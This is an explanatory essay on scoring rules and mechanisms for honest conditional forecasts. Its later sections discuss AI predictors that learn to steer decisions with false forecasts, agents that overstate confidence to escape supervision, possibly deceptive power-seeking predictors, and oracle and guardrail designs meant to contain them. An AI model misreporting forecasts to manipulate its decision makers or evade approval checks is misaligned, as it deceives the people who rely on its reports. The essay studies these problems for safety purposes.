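The contest can also make honesty strictly best for every action. Under the disagreement-seeking rule, the decision maker takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. If both forecasters report 0.1 for B when the honest forecast is 0.25, either can switch to 0.25. The decision maker then takes B because its forecasts differ, and the forecaster who switched expects to gain 0.0225. Hudson proved that complete honesty is the only equilibrium. In that equilibrium the forecasts agree, so the decision maker takes A.

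This scheme is strictly proper and always leads to the best action, which no scheme for a single forecaster can achieve under the max rule. Like the lottery, it relies on a threat to take bad actions. But if everyone is honest, the decision maker never has to carry out the threat, whereas the lottery sometimes selects bad actions even then.

This rule works only if the forecasters agree exactly. If one reports 0.25 for B and the other reports 0.26, the decision maker has to take B. Real forecasters will differ slightly about almost every action, so the rule would in effect choose an action without regard to how good it is. The optimistic and averaging rules are much less sensitive to small disagreements. Both would still choose A here, and when small errors do change the choice, the action taken is usually close to the best.

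### Randomising only over acceptable actions

By randomising a little, a decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions without this fragility. Competing forecasters can't rule out an action by making it look terrible, as a single forecaster could. The decision maker can therefore randomise over only the actions they would be prepared to take, and can make the chance of taking any but the best one as small as they like.

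Suppose the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast, excludes any action below 0.05, and, if both A and B remain, takes the better-looking one 90% of the time. A lone forecaster could profit under a similar rule by reporting 0.01 for A. In the contest, one forecaster's 0.01 has no effect if the other reports 0.5. If both report 0.01, either can switch to 0.5. A is then considered again and taken 90% of the time, which gives the forecaster who switched an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.49² ≈ 0.216.

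Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, all the forecasters are honest about each action that has some chance of being taken, as long as the optimistic decision rule meets two conditions. Making the forecast for an action more favourable must never rule out that action, and making it less favourable must never rule out any other action. The rule in this example meets both conditions.

These conditions guarantee honest forecasts for the actions in the lottery, but lies about excluded actions could still affect which actions are in it. Suppose there is a third action, C, with a 0.2 chance, and the decision maker excludes every action whose forecast is below the average of all three. Honest forecasts average about 0.32, so only A remains. If everyone reports 0 for C, the average falls to 0.25 and B stays in. A third condition rules this out by requiring that changing an excluded action's forecast,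 without bringing the action back in, does not affect the other actions' probabilities of being chosen. Under all three conditions, every equilibrium gives each action the same probability of being chosen as honest forecasts would.

The zero-sum contest answers the main objection to the lottery, because the decision maker never has to promise to release a dangerous pathogen if a random draw selects it. If the forecasters know that the release would be disastrous, they can't profit from making it look acceptable, because one of them would gain by exposing the exaggeration. Their forecasts for the excluded actions may still be wrong, but the decision maker learns that those actions fall below the threshold.

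The decision maker also doesn't have to know the exact probability of each action, because the scores aren't divided by it. This means no payment is multiplied a hundredfold because an action was unlikely. But forecasters gain little from being honest about actions that are rarely taken. If both forecasters report 0.1 for B and the lottery takes B 10% of the time, a forecaster who corrects the number gains only 0.00225 in expectation. If the lottery takes B 1% of the time, the gain is a tenth of that. Dividing the scores by the probability would make the expected gain 0.0225 in both cases.

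### Other scoring rules that might work

Hudson proved that a symmetric score for several forecasters must have the zero-sum form if it is quasi-strictly proper with some decision rule, whatever the decision maker's preferences. The designer can choose only the underlying score s and the extra payment that depends on the other forecasters' reports.

The curve G(p), an honest forecaster's expected score, helps explain why. A symmetric score doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones, so it can stop forecasters from steering the decision only by giving them the same expected score for honesty about every action. That requires a flat curve, which a single forecaster can't have if the score is strictly proper. But two honest forecasters have the same curve, so subtracting one's expected score from the other's leaves zero for every p.

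The 2024 version of the theorem was slightly too broad. It covered every symmetric score for which all equilibria lead to the best action and to honest forecasts for it. A score can meet that definition without being zero-sum, because the payments can be changed for cases where the forecasters are far from equilibrium. For example, the decision maker could use the two-forecaster contest and also fine both forecasters 0.01 whenever their forecasts for the action taken differ by more than 0.9. The fine is too small to deter a forecaster from exploiting the other's lie, so the equilibria remain as good as before, but the payments no longer always add up to zero.

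The 2025 definition of quasi-strictly proper excludes such cases by requiring that, once the decision maker has taken an action, each forecaster does strictly best by reporting honestly about that action, whatever the others reported. The fine violates this condition. If the action's true chance is 0.95 and the rival reports 0, an honest forecaster expects 0.8925 after the fine, while a forecaster who reports 0.9 avoids the fine and expects 0.9.

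The theorem does not cover schemes with asymmetric scores, such as the success bonus. A later section discusses the objection that these simpler schemes can do most of what the contest does. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems, so developers would have to build in a zero-sum score deliberately.

### Searching through many actions

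Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's influence only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, without saying what they would order. If a forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap and be disappointed by it. The professor could avoid this by asking about every dish at every restaurant, but would then have hundreds of forecasts to compare.

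A binary search reduces the number of comparisons needed to choose an action. The decision maker splits the actions into two halves and asks for a forecast of what would happen if the final choice came from each half. The decision maker keeps the half with the better forecast and splits it again, repeating this until one action is left. With 1,024 actions this takes ten comparisons, and with about a million it takes twenty.

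The main theorem still applies over several rounds, even though the forecasts in early rounds depend on what the decision maker will do in later ones. Suppose there are four actions with chances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1, and the decision maker pairs the first with the last. By the theorem, the decision maker would choose the first action in a final comparison between those two. Forecasters in the opening round can work this out, so the honest forecast for that pair is 0.5. Likewise, the honest forecast for the other pair is 0.4. The opening round is then an ordinary comparison between 0.5 and 0.4, and the theorem applies again. The same reasoning, working backwards from the last round, covers any number of actions.

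This argument requires the extra payment in the zero-sum score to be zero. Otherwise forecasters might choose their early answers to increase their payments on later questions.

Hudson also found a way to identify the best action with a single comparison. The decision maker first asks a forecaster to predict which action the decision maker will take, and pays for accuracy with an ordinary score instead of a zero-sum one. The zero-sum contest then compares the predicted action with the set of all the others. If the predicted action is the best one, the decision maker takes it. Otherwise, the decision maker takes the best action in the other set, and the prediction is wrong. The forecaster therefore does best by naming the best action.

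The professor now has to compare only two forecasts, but the forecasters still have to work out which of the hundreds of dishes is best.

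## Asking only for the best action and its value

The professor choosing lunch could skip the forecasts and ask a well-informed friend what to order. A decision maker who will take only one action has little use for forecasts about the others, and nobody can check those forecasts. On this view, the decision maker should pay the forecaster only for recommending an action and predicting how well it will turn out. If that action becomes unavailable, the decision maker can ask again about the remaining ones.

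Asking only for the best action and its value doesn't by itself stop the forecaster from steering the decision. A forecaster who earns the Brier score on the recommended action will still recommend B, because its outcome is more predictable, and no longer has to give a false forecast for A. The payment has to make the forecaster want the better action.

### Selling shares in the outcome

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) worked out which payments do this. A decision scoring rule pays the forecaster according to the stated value of the recommended action and the utility the decision maker obtains. The simplest one gives the forecaster a fixed share in the project, such as one dollar per unit of utility. The forecaster then wants what the decision maker wants and recommends A. But the payment doesn't depend on the value the forecaster states, so the decision maker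 doesn't learn how good A is.

The decision maker can learn this by selling shares at a rising price. Each share pays one dollar if the recommended action succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as the forecaster buys, reaching 50 cents at one share and a dollar at two. A forecaster who recommends A and believes that it has a 0.5 chance of success will stop at one share, because any further purchase would cost more than its expected payoff. The size of the purchase therefore reveals the forecaster's belief. In practice, the forecaster states a value r, and the decision maker charges r² dollars for the matching 2r shares.

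| Recommended action | Stated value | Shares | Total price | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

This price schedule reproduces Othman and Sandholm's score, the Brier score with one point added for success. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to a sale of this kind. The forecaster receives

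f(r)u − c(r),

where u is the utility obtained, f(r) is the number of shares that go with a stated value of r, and c(r) is their total price. The number of shares must never be negative and must never fall as r rises. The price of each additional share must equal the stated value at which the forecaster would buy it.

An honest forecaster's expected profit then grows with the action's true value, at a rate equal to the number of shares held, so the forecaster recommends the best action. The price schedule must also be the same for every action, since a discount on shares in one action would be a reason to recommend it. A forecaster with a negative number of shares would profit from failure and recommend a bad action. If utilities can be negative, the decision maker can give out free shares at the start so that even a pessimistic forecaster still holds a positive number.

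The scheme also works for a decision maker with private evidence, such as an unopened test result. Suppose the result is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, A's chance of success is 0.8 after a favourable result and 0.2 after an unfavourable one, and B's chance is 0.25 either way. The forecaster recommends A if the result is favourable and B if it isn't, which raises the overall chance of success to 0.525, from 0.5 if A were always taken. The decision maker sells separate shares for each result, which pay only if that result occurs and the action succeeds, so the share for a favourable result is worth 0.4 and the other is worth 0.125. The decision maker can also pay for a forecast of the test result with an ordinary proper score, because the recommendation can't change the result.

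### Why the rest of the forecast is out of reach

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected utility determines the whole forecast. With three or more outcomes, a certain modest profit and a gamble can have the same expected utility. Chen and Kash's score for such decisions did not distinguish between the two, and Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward the forecaster for distinguishing them. The decision maker can get an honest recommendation and an honest expected utility, but cannot give the forecaster a strict incentive to report an honest variance or probability of disaster.

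Let V be the most that a forecaster can expect to earn by recommending an action with a given distribution of outcomes. If one action has a higher expected utility than another, its V must be at least as high, or the forecaster would recommend the worse action. Two actions with the same expected utility must therefore have the same V. Otherwise, a tiny improvement to the action with the lower V would make it the better action, but the forecaster would still earn more by recommending the other one.

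Each report fixes a payment for every outcome, so its expected payment is a linear function of the true probabilities, and it can never exceed V. Among distributions with the same expected utility, V is flat, so an expected payment that equals V anywhere except at the edge of that set must equal V throughout it. A report that is optimal for one distribution is therefore optimal for every other distribution with the same expected utility, provided that the report doesn't rule out an outcome that could occur. For example, a forecaster who expects the gamble can describe something close to the certain profit without lowering their expected payment.

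The theorem covers decision makers who maximise expected utility, but Chen and colleagues also allowed for other preferences. Their recommendation rules pay one expert to recommend an action and forecast its outcome, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. They proved that such a rule exists exactly when a convex function over outcome distributions can represent the decision maker's preferences. Expected utility meets this condition because it is linear in the probabilities, and linear functions are convex.

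A tournament organiser who wants evenly matched games doesn't qualify. The organiser prefers a pairing where the home player has a 0.5 chance of winning to pairings where the chance is 0.25 or 0.75. But the expert's best expected payment is a convex function of the probabilities, so it can't be higher at 0.5 than at both 0.25 and 0.75. Under any payment rule, an expert choosing between the even pairing and a lopsided one will sometimes have no reason to recommend the even one.

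If the function is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution honestly. This would suit a company that values predictability for its own sake as well as profit, because a proper score pays more for predictable outcomes. The expert needs to know only the payments, not the company's preferences.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues considered a forecaster who receives the decision maker's utility. This forecaster wants the best action to be taken under any decision rule, but will sometimes misreport to bring that about. The committee in the earlier example dismisses any forecast above 0.45 as hype, so the forecaster would report 0.45 for A instead of 0.5 to get the committee to take the better action. Under the max rule, honesty is optimal, but so are many false forecasts that lead to the same choice.

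To make honesty about the chosen action strictly best, they add a small proper score to the utility. They assume the decision maker knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some Δ. With utility and score both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecaster receives the utility plus Δ times the score. The score term is at most Δ, so it can't make up for the utility the forecaster would lose by steering the decision maker towards a worse action.

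In the running example the gap is 0.25, so the decision maker can use a weight of 0.2. Adding one point to the Brier score makes it range from 0 to 1. An honest forecast then has an expected score of 0.75 for A and 0.8125 for B. The forecaster expects a payment of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 if the decision maker takes A, and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125 if the decision maker takes B, so steering the decision maker towards B would lower the expected payment by 0.2375. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for A, the decision maker still takes A, and the expected payment falls by 0.002.

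With only two outcomes, the decision maker doesn't need to know the gap, because the reward is again the Brier score plus a bonus for success, and the bonus is larger than necessary. With more outcomes, the gap matters. Suppose action C always brings an outcome worth 0.5, while action D brings one worth 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise one worth nothing. D is better by 0.01. But the many-outcome version of the Brier score, put on the same scale, gives an honest forecaster 1 for C and about 0.75 for D. If the reward is the outcome's worth plus 0.2 times this score, the forecaster expects 0.7 from C and 0.66 from D, and so prefers C.

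This example also shows why the scheme doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem. They require a rule to work whatever the forecaster believes, even when two actions are almost equally good, and the flat surface in their argument depends on such near-ties. Boeken and colleagues assume that near-ties don't occur. That may be reasonable for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, which will clearly turn out either good or bad, but a decision maker who knows little about the actions will often have no basis for assuming it.

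A wrong guess about the gap does limited damage. The score can add at most its weight, so the forecaster can never gain by steering towards an action that is worse by more than that weight. A decision maker who knows nothing about the gap could use a weight of 0.01 and risk at most 0.01 in expected utility. But the reward for accuracy would then be very small. Misstating a probability of success by 0.1 would lower the forecaster's expected payment by only 0.0001, unless the decision maker scaled up the whole payment.

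### One forecaster to recommend, another to predict

Hudson's zero-sum contest gets an honest distribution for the best action without assuming a gap, but it needs two forecasters with the same knowledge. When Hudson presented an early version, Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two forecasters. One recommends an action and earns money in proportion to the resulting utility. The other forecasts that action's outcome and earns an ordinary proper score.

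In the running example, the recommender expects 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B, so it recommends A. The predictor would rather forecast B, but it cannot influence the choice and does best by reporting 0.5 for A. The decision maker gets the best action the recommender knows of and an honest forecast of its outcome, even if the recommender and the predictor disagree.

The predictor can safely see the recommendation, and the recommender's estimate of its value, before making a forecast. But if the recommender sees the predictor's forecasts for A and B before choosing, the predictor can again understate A to get B recommended. The recommender therefore has to choose without any information that only the predictor has.

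Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved a more general result about experts with different information. If an expert's private information could overturn anything the others have said, any mechanism that leads to the best action must in effect pay that expert by a proper decision scoring rule. The mechanism can't let that expert profit when the project fails, which rules out short-selling. Hudson's contest does let a forecaster profit from failure, but it doesn't contradict this result because none of its forecasters has information that the others lack.

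### Judging outcomes or judging forecasts

Hudson replied that the main difference was that the contest doesn't need a utility function. Hudson argued that if people could specify one properly, they could train an AI system to pursue it directly and wouldn't need forecasts.

Paying the recommender by utility also gives them a reason to tamper with how that utility is measured. A consultant whose fee depends on patient satisfaction gains from any trick that raises the survey results. A forecaster in the contest who could alter the records would gain by making them match their own forecasts, but would have no general reason to make the results look good.

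Oesterheld answered that the decision maker doesn't have to write down a utility function beforehand. A health ministry could wait a year, judge how well its policy had worked, and pay the forecaster accordingly. The ministry could also choose the policy itself. The forecaster would report a distribution for each policy, the ministry would take the policy whose distribution it liked best, and the payment would still depend on the utility obtained. A forecaster who knew nothing about the ministry's preferences would have a reason to be honest about every policy, because the ministry might choose any of them.

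This reply weakens Hudson's objection but leaves a practical difficulty. The ministry's bill would depend on its own judgment of success, so it could save money by calling a good result disappointing. An outside assessor would help, although the forecaster might then try to please the assessor.

They also disagreed about which judgments people make well. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose while looking at the full distributions than for a stated utility function to effectively determine the choice, since such a function can leave out bad outcomes. Oesterheld pointed out that the ministry can look at the distributions under either scheme. He also doubted that people are good at comparing them, because a full forecast of a policy assigns probabilities to an enormous number of outcomes and people make systematic mistakes about risk. Forecasters might therefore look for actions whose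 distributions appeal to people instead of actions that are good. He expected people to judge a single outcome, after it had happened, much more reliably.

Oesterheld's point is convincing for ordinary outcomes, but rare disasters are a problem for payment by results. Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.01, so its expected value is −9.01. A forecaster who holds a full share but can't pay more than 10 expects to earn 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, and so recommends the action. A one-percent share would reduce the possible loss to 10, which the forecaster can pay, but an ordinary success would then earn only 0.01. The contest avoids this problem because its payments depend on the forecasters' errors, not the size of the disaster.

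Oesterheld conceded that the contest has one advantage, which is that it works for preferences that don't amount to maximising expected utility. Suppose the ministry rejects any policy with more than a 1% chance of overwhelming the hospitals, and otherwise takes the one with the largest economic benefit. It prefers a benefit of 8 with a 0.5% risk to a benefit of 10 with a 2% risk. To reproduce that choice, a payment by results would have to include a deduction of more than 133 if the hospitals were overwhelmed. But the ministry also prefers a benefit of 10 with a 0.9% risk to a benefit of 9.5 with no risk, which requires a deduction below 56, so no single deduction reproduces both choices. The contest avoids this problem because the ministry only has to rank the forecasts.

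Oesterheld didn't consider this advantage very important because he thought a decision maker was more likely to want to maximise expected utility. But many organisations set limits on acceptable risk, and these limits can't simply be expressed as a value for each outcome.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about the payment, but many experts also care about what the decision maker does. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a strategy officer who asks a division head to estimate demand for a new product. The division gains influence if the company develops the product. Boutilier's model is simpler than the problem of conditional forecasts in one respect, because demand doesn't depend on the decision and the company can score the forecast whether or not it develops the product.

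Suppose the officer develops the product if the reported chance of high demand is at least 0.5, and development is worth 0.1 to the head. A head who believes the chance is 0.4 can report 0.5, which lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 but brings a private benefit of 0.1. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule that pays the expert a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. Here the officer would deduct 0.1 whenever the company developed the product. The head's total gain would then equal the Brier score, so the head would do best to report honestly. Boutilier proved that every proper compensation rule has this form.

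The deduction might make the head refuse to take part. Paying the head a fixed fee of 0.35 would prevent this, because an honest head would then always expect at least the 0.1 that guaranteed development would bring. The officer doesn't need to reveal the threshold beforehand, only to promise to deduct whatever benefit the head gets from the decision.

The officer has to know how much that benefit is worth. If the officer knows only that it is between 0.08 and 0.12, deducting 0.1 leaves an incentive to lie of at most 0.02. A head whose benefit is 0.12 would still exaggerate any belief between about 0.36 and 0.5. Multiplying the Brier score by ten would narrow that range to about 0.455 to 0.5, where the officer is nearly indifferent anyway. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and notes that the score needs to punish errors severely only near the points where the decision changes.

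The same deduction works with payment by utility. If the forecaster in the running example privately gains 0.3 when the decision maker takes B, one share makes B worth 0.55 to the forecaster and A worth 0.5. The decision maker can deduct 0.3 if the forecaster recommends B, or give the forecaster a second share, which makes A worth 1 and B worth 0.8. With a second share, the decision maker doesn't need to know the exact private gain, but pays more.

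AI systems can have such a stake too. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that state how confident they are in an action and may proceed only if that number is high enough. If training rewards an agent both for accurate confidence and for acting without supervision, overstating its confidence can increase its reward. For an agent with a 0.85 chance of success and an approval threshold of 0.9, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.85 raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0025. One of the paper's two proposed solutions is to separate the roles, as Oesterheld suggested for forecasters.

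### When nobody else knows the stake

A decision maker who approximately knows an expert's stake can get approximately honest forecasts, but exact honesty is much harder to get. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) considered an expert who privately knows both the probability of some event and how much they want the decision maker to act (their stake). Suppose there are two possible stakes, and an expert with either one could hold any belief about the event. Cowgill proved that if a mechanism asks only for the belief and always makes honesty optimal, the decision can't depend on the answer, however close together the two stakes are.

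The proof compares two experts whose stakes are 0.1 and 0.2. After a report of p, the decision maker acts with probability x(p). If both experts believe p and report it, they expect the same payments, so their expected total gains differ by (0.2 − 0.1)x(p).

Now suppose their belief changes slightly. Honesty was already optimal, so the small change in their reports has almost no effect on their expected gains. Those gains change only because the experts now give different weights to the payments they would get if the event happens and if it doesn't, and this effect is the same for both experts. The difference between their expected gains therefore stays constant as p varies, so x(p) can't vary either.

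Cowgill assumes that the decision maker eventually learns whether the event occurred, whatever the decision. A decision maker who sees the outcome only after acting has fewer payments to choose from, so the impossibility holds in that case too. Even so, Boutilier's bounds show that a decision maker who tolerates small lies can still act on forecasts from interested experts.

The decision maker can also ask about the stake. In Cowgill's example, a firm gains 1 from expanding its capacity if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. Only the division manager knows the chance of high demand and their own stake in expansion, which is worth between 0 and 1 to them. The firm offers to expand if the manager agrees to pay 1 if demand turns out to be low. A manager with stake θ who believes the chance of high demand is p expects to gain θ − (1 − p), and so accepts when θ + p is at least 1.

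The firm may then expand even when the forecast alone would not justify it. For example, a manager with a stake of 0.8 who believes that the chance of high demand is 0.3 will accept the offer. The firm expects to lose 0.4 from the expansion itself but to receive 0.7 from the manager, for a net gain of 0.3. Cowgill proved that no other mechanism earns the firm more on average if every stake between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the manager believes.

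The manager pays nothing if the firm doesn't expand, so this contract would work even if the firm could observe demand only after expanding. But the firm never learns the manager's forecast, only that optimism and private interest together were enough for the manager to accept the risk.

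## Predictors with no stake in what their forecasts cause

The remedies so far are designed for a forecaster that wants a high score or a particular decision, and they adjust the payments until honesty serves that aim. Developers choose how to train an AI forecaster, so they might instead try to build one that has no such aim. A system that reported its beliefs without regard to what the reports caused would give 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B however the decision maker used the numbers, so it would have no more reason to lie about a rejected action than about the chosen one.

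Training could still produce a system that steers decisions. Even a system that doesn't steer them can be wrong about an action nobody has tried, and there is no outcome to correct the mistake.

### How a trained predictor could come to steer

Developers train most predictors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved its score on recorded cases. Suppose the decision maker takes A with a probability φ that rises smoothly with r_A, the forecast for A. The expected Brier score then changes with r_A at the rate

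2φ(p_A − r_A) + φ′(S_A − S_B),

where p_A is A's true probability of success, φ′ is the rate at which φ rises, and S_A and S_B are the expected scores if the decision maker takes A or B. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the gain from changing the decision. With honest forecasts S_A is 0.0625 below S_B, so this term pushes the forecast for A down. Ordinary training leaves it out, because it treats each recorded outcome as given.

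Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise anyway. One is that a model may search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. If the comparison takes the decision into account, a forecast of 0.2 for A has a higher expected score than 0.5. Developers could build such a model on purpose, or training could produce one.

Selection among models can have the same effect. Suppose a company uses each of many models to guide 100 decisions like the one between A and B, and keeps the model with the best average score. A model that happens to forecast 0.2 for A will outscore an honest one more than 99% of the time, even though no gradient rewarded the error. Hudson notes that economic competition could also select for steering.

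Steering could also come from how a model generalises. A model trained only on historical data might have learned to report its beliefs or to get the best score it can. Both habits give the same answers as long as forecasts can't affect outcomes, but they give different answers once people act on the forecasts. Finally, developers may one day train powerful models without gradients, in which case the missing term would not prevent steering.

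In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that developers who know only that they trained a language model to predict can't tell how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. The model might be a loose collection of heuristics, a model of the world that produces predictions, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. Hubinger and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because prediction is a simple objective that they think is easier to get a model to adopt than any other they know of.

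They also assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each forecast as good as possible and never makes one worse to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its future forecasts. But it could still lie about A, because it benefits from that lie within a single forecast. To prevent the lie, the predictor would also have to ignore how its current forecast affects the current outcome.

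### Training on data the forecast could not affect

The simplest proposal is to train only on outcomes that were settled before the model forecast them. Honest forecasts then score best on every case in the data, and no forecast can raise its score by changing a decision. The model may still not be honest when its forecasts do affect decisions, because this training can't distinguish a model that reports its beliefs from one that pursues its score.

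Historical data also contain outcomes only for actions that people took. If nobody has tried an action, the model has to extrapolate from similar ones to forecast its outcome.

A model's forecast for an action also depends on how people chose that action in the records it learned from. Hubinger and colleagues point out that conditioning a model on a later event changes what it infers about earlier ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, learning that a patient got a drug can suggest that the patient was already severely ill. Suppose the drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among the rest. Severe cases make up 90% of the patients who get the drug and 10% of those who don't. In the records, 36.5% of treated patients die and only 15% of untreated ones do, although the drug helps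 both severe and milder cases. A forecast of death for a patient "who gets the drug" may be honest and accurate about the records, yet it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

A model trained on past data may not learn to predict the future. Hubinger and colleagues found that an early GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic when they had earlier dates. This evidence is old, and they describe it as preliminary. They suggest training on data in chronological order, so that the model always has to predict later records from earlier ones.

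### An oracle whose scored answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle pursues its reward and is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. They make it safe by rewarding it only when nobody reads its answers.

After the oracle answers, a random device decides what happens next. With a small probability it triggers an "erasure", which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

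R = I_E S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only in cases where its answer has no readers and so can't influence F. Its best answer is therefore the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company's profit after a published forecast was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true after publication. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that were kept hidden.

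Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe the wrong world, because the reader knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. But that may be the right world for a warning to describe. In the social distancing example, if ministers wouldn't act without a forecast, the oracle would forecast many infections, and the ministers could then prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead people to make them false.

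Heitzig's objection does not apply to forecasts for separate actions if forecast-invariance holds, because an action's chance of success is then the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The outcomes are hard to get, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the forecast has been erased unread.

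With several actions, the decision maker must choose which one to test without using the forecasts. Suppose erasures happen in 2% of decisions, and the decision maker tosses a coin between A and B whenever one does. Each forecast then has a 1% chance of being scored, whatever the oracle reports, so the oracle does strictly best by forecasting honestly for both actions. In the other 98% of decisions, the decision maker can follow the max rule.

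This amounts to a lottery with full support. The overall chance of success is 0.4975, the same as when the decision maker takes B 1% of the time. The oracle can't affect the coin, so the scores don't have to be divided by anything and none becomes enormous. But the incentive is weak, since reporting 0.2 for A lowers the expected score by only 0.0009 per decision. And the oracle has a reason to be honest about a disastrous action only if the decision maker is prepared to test it.

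Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast what will happen once people read the second oracle's answer.

Later papers vary this design. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a system that alternates between a mode in which people read its answers and one in which it can earn rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea as two parallel worlds, where the reward depends only on the world in which nobody reads the answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. However, if the planning model is wrong about an untried action, the imagined erasures won't reveal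 the error.

### Training towards a fixed set of beliefs

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to avoid producing a system that pursues any reward. They define honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest predictor can still be wrong, but its answers depend on the data, its initial assumptions and the type of model, and never on how desirable the answers' effects would be.

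The developers start with a prior, a broad set of initial probabilities for different accounts of how the world works, and a dataset that stays fixed during training. Bayes' rule determines the posterior, the probability each statement should have given the data. The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers, including those about the future, are from the posterior, and is zero only if they all match. Each record in the dataset is marked as either a direct observation or something a particular person said. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write without taking on their goals.

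The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its forecasts. Developers therefore can't keep whichever of many models did best on live decisions. They can add outcomes observed after a forecast to the data for a new training run, but they can't use those outcomes to choose between versions of the current predictor.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats an answer as an intervention, as if someone had set it from outside, so it draws no conclusions from the answer about earlier events. Treating actions the same way would solve the problem in the drug example, because the predictor would forecast what would happen if a doctor gave the drug to this patient, instead of what usually happens to patients who get it.

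Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Under their definition, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled version alike for any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor that is itself invariant gives the same answers after the reshuffling.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a number line. It moves right with the probability that the predictor announces, as long as this is between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without losing accuracy. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor that favours moving right at −5 must favour moving left equally strongly at +5. It therefore can't drive the marker to +10 from both positions. They concede that it could still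 drive the marker to 0.

A preference for predictable outcomes might persist for a similar reason, since it favors neither success nor failure. The training objective has to rule it out. A predictor that reports 0.2 for A when the posterior is 0.5 has not reached the minimum of that objective.

### Honest errors about untried actions

The posterior assigns a probability of success to every action, including untried ones. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. A forecast for a new drug can therefore draw on chemistry and on trials of related drugs. With little relevant evidence, the posterior stays close to the prior, and an honest forecast may be far from the truth.

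Suppose the predictor's posterior for A is 0.2 because of poor data, although A's true chance is 0.5. The predictor honestly reports 0.2, and the decision maker takes B, just as it did after the lie about A. All the new records concern B, so retraining on them may not correct the forecast for A.

If the predictor instead honestly reports 0.6 for B, the decision maker takes B and sees it fail three times in four. Retraining can then correct the forecast. Pessimistic errors aren't tested this way, so the lottery can still be a useful source of data even when the predictor needs no incentive to be honest.

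### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with larger harms. They would put the predictor behind a guardrail that withholds any answer forecast to raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises those odds above a set limit. At every stage of training, they prove, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

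C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

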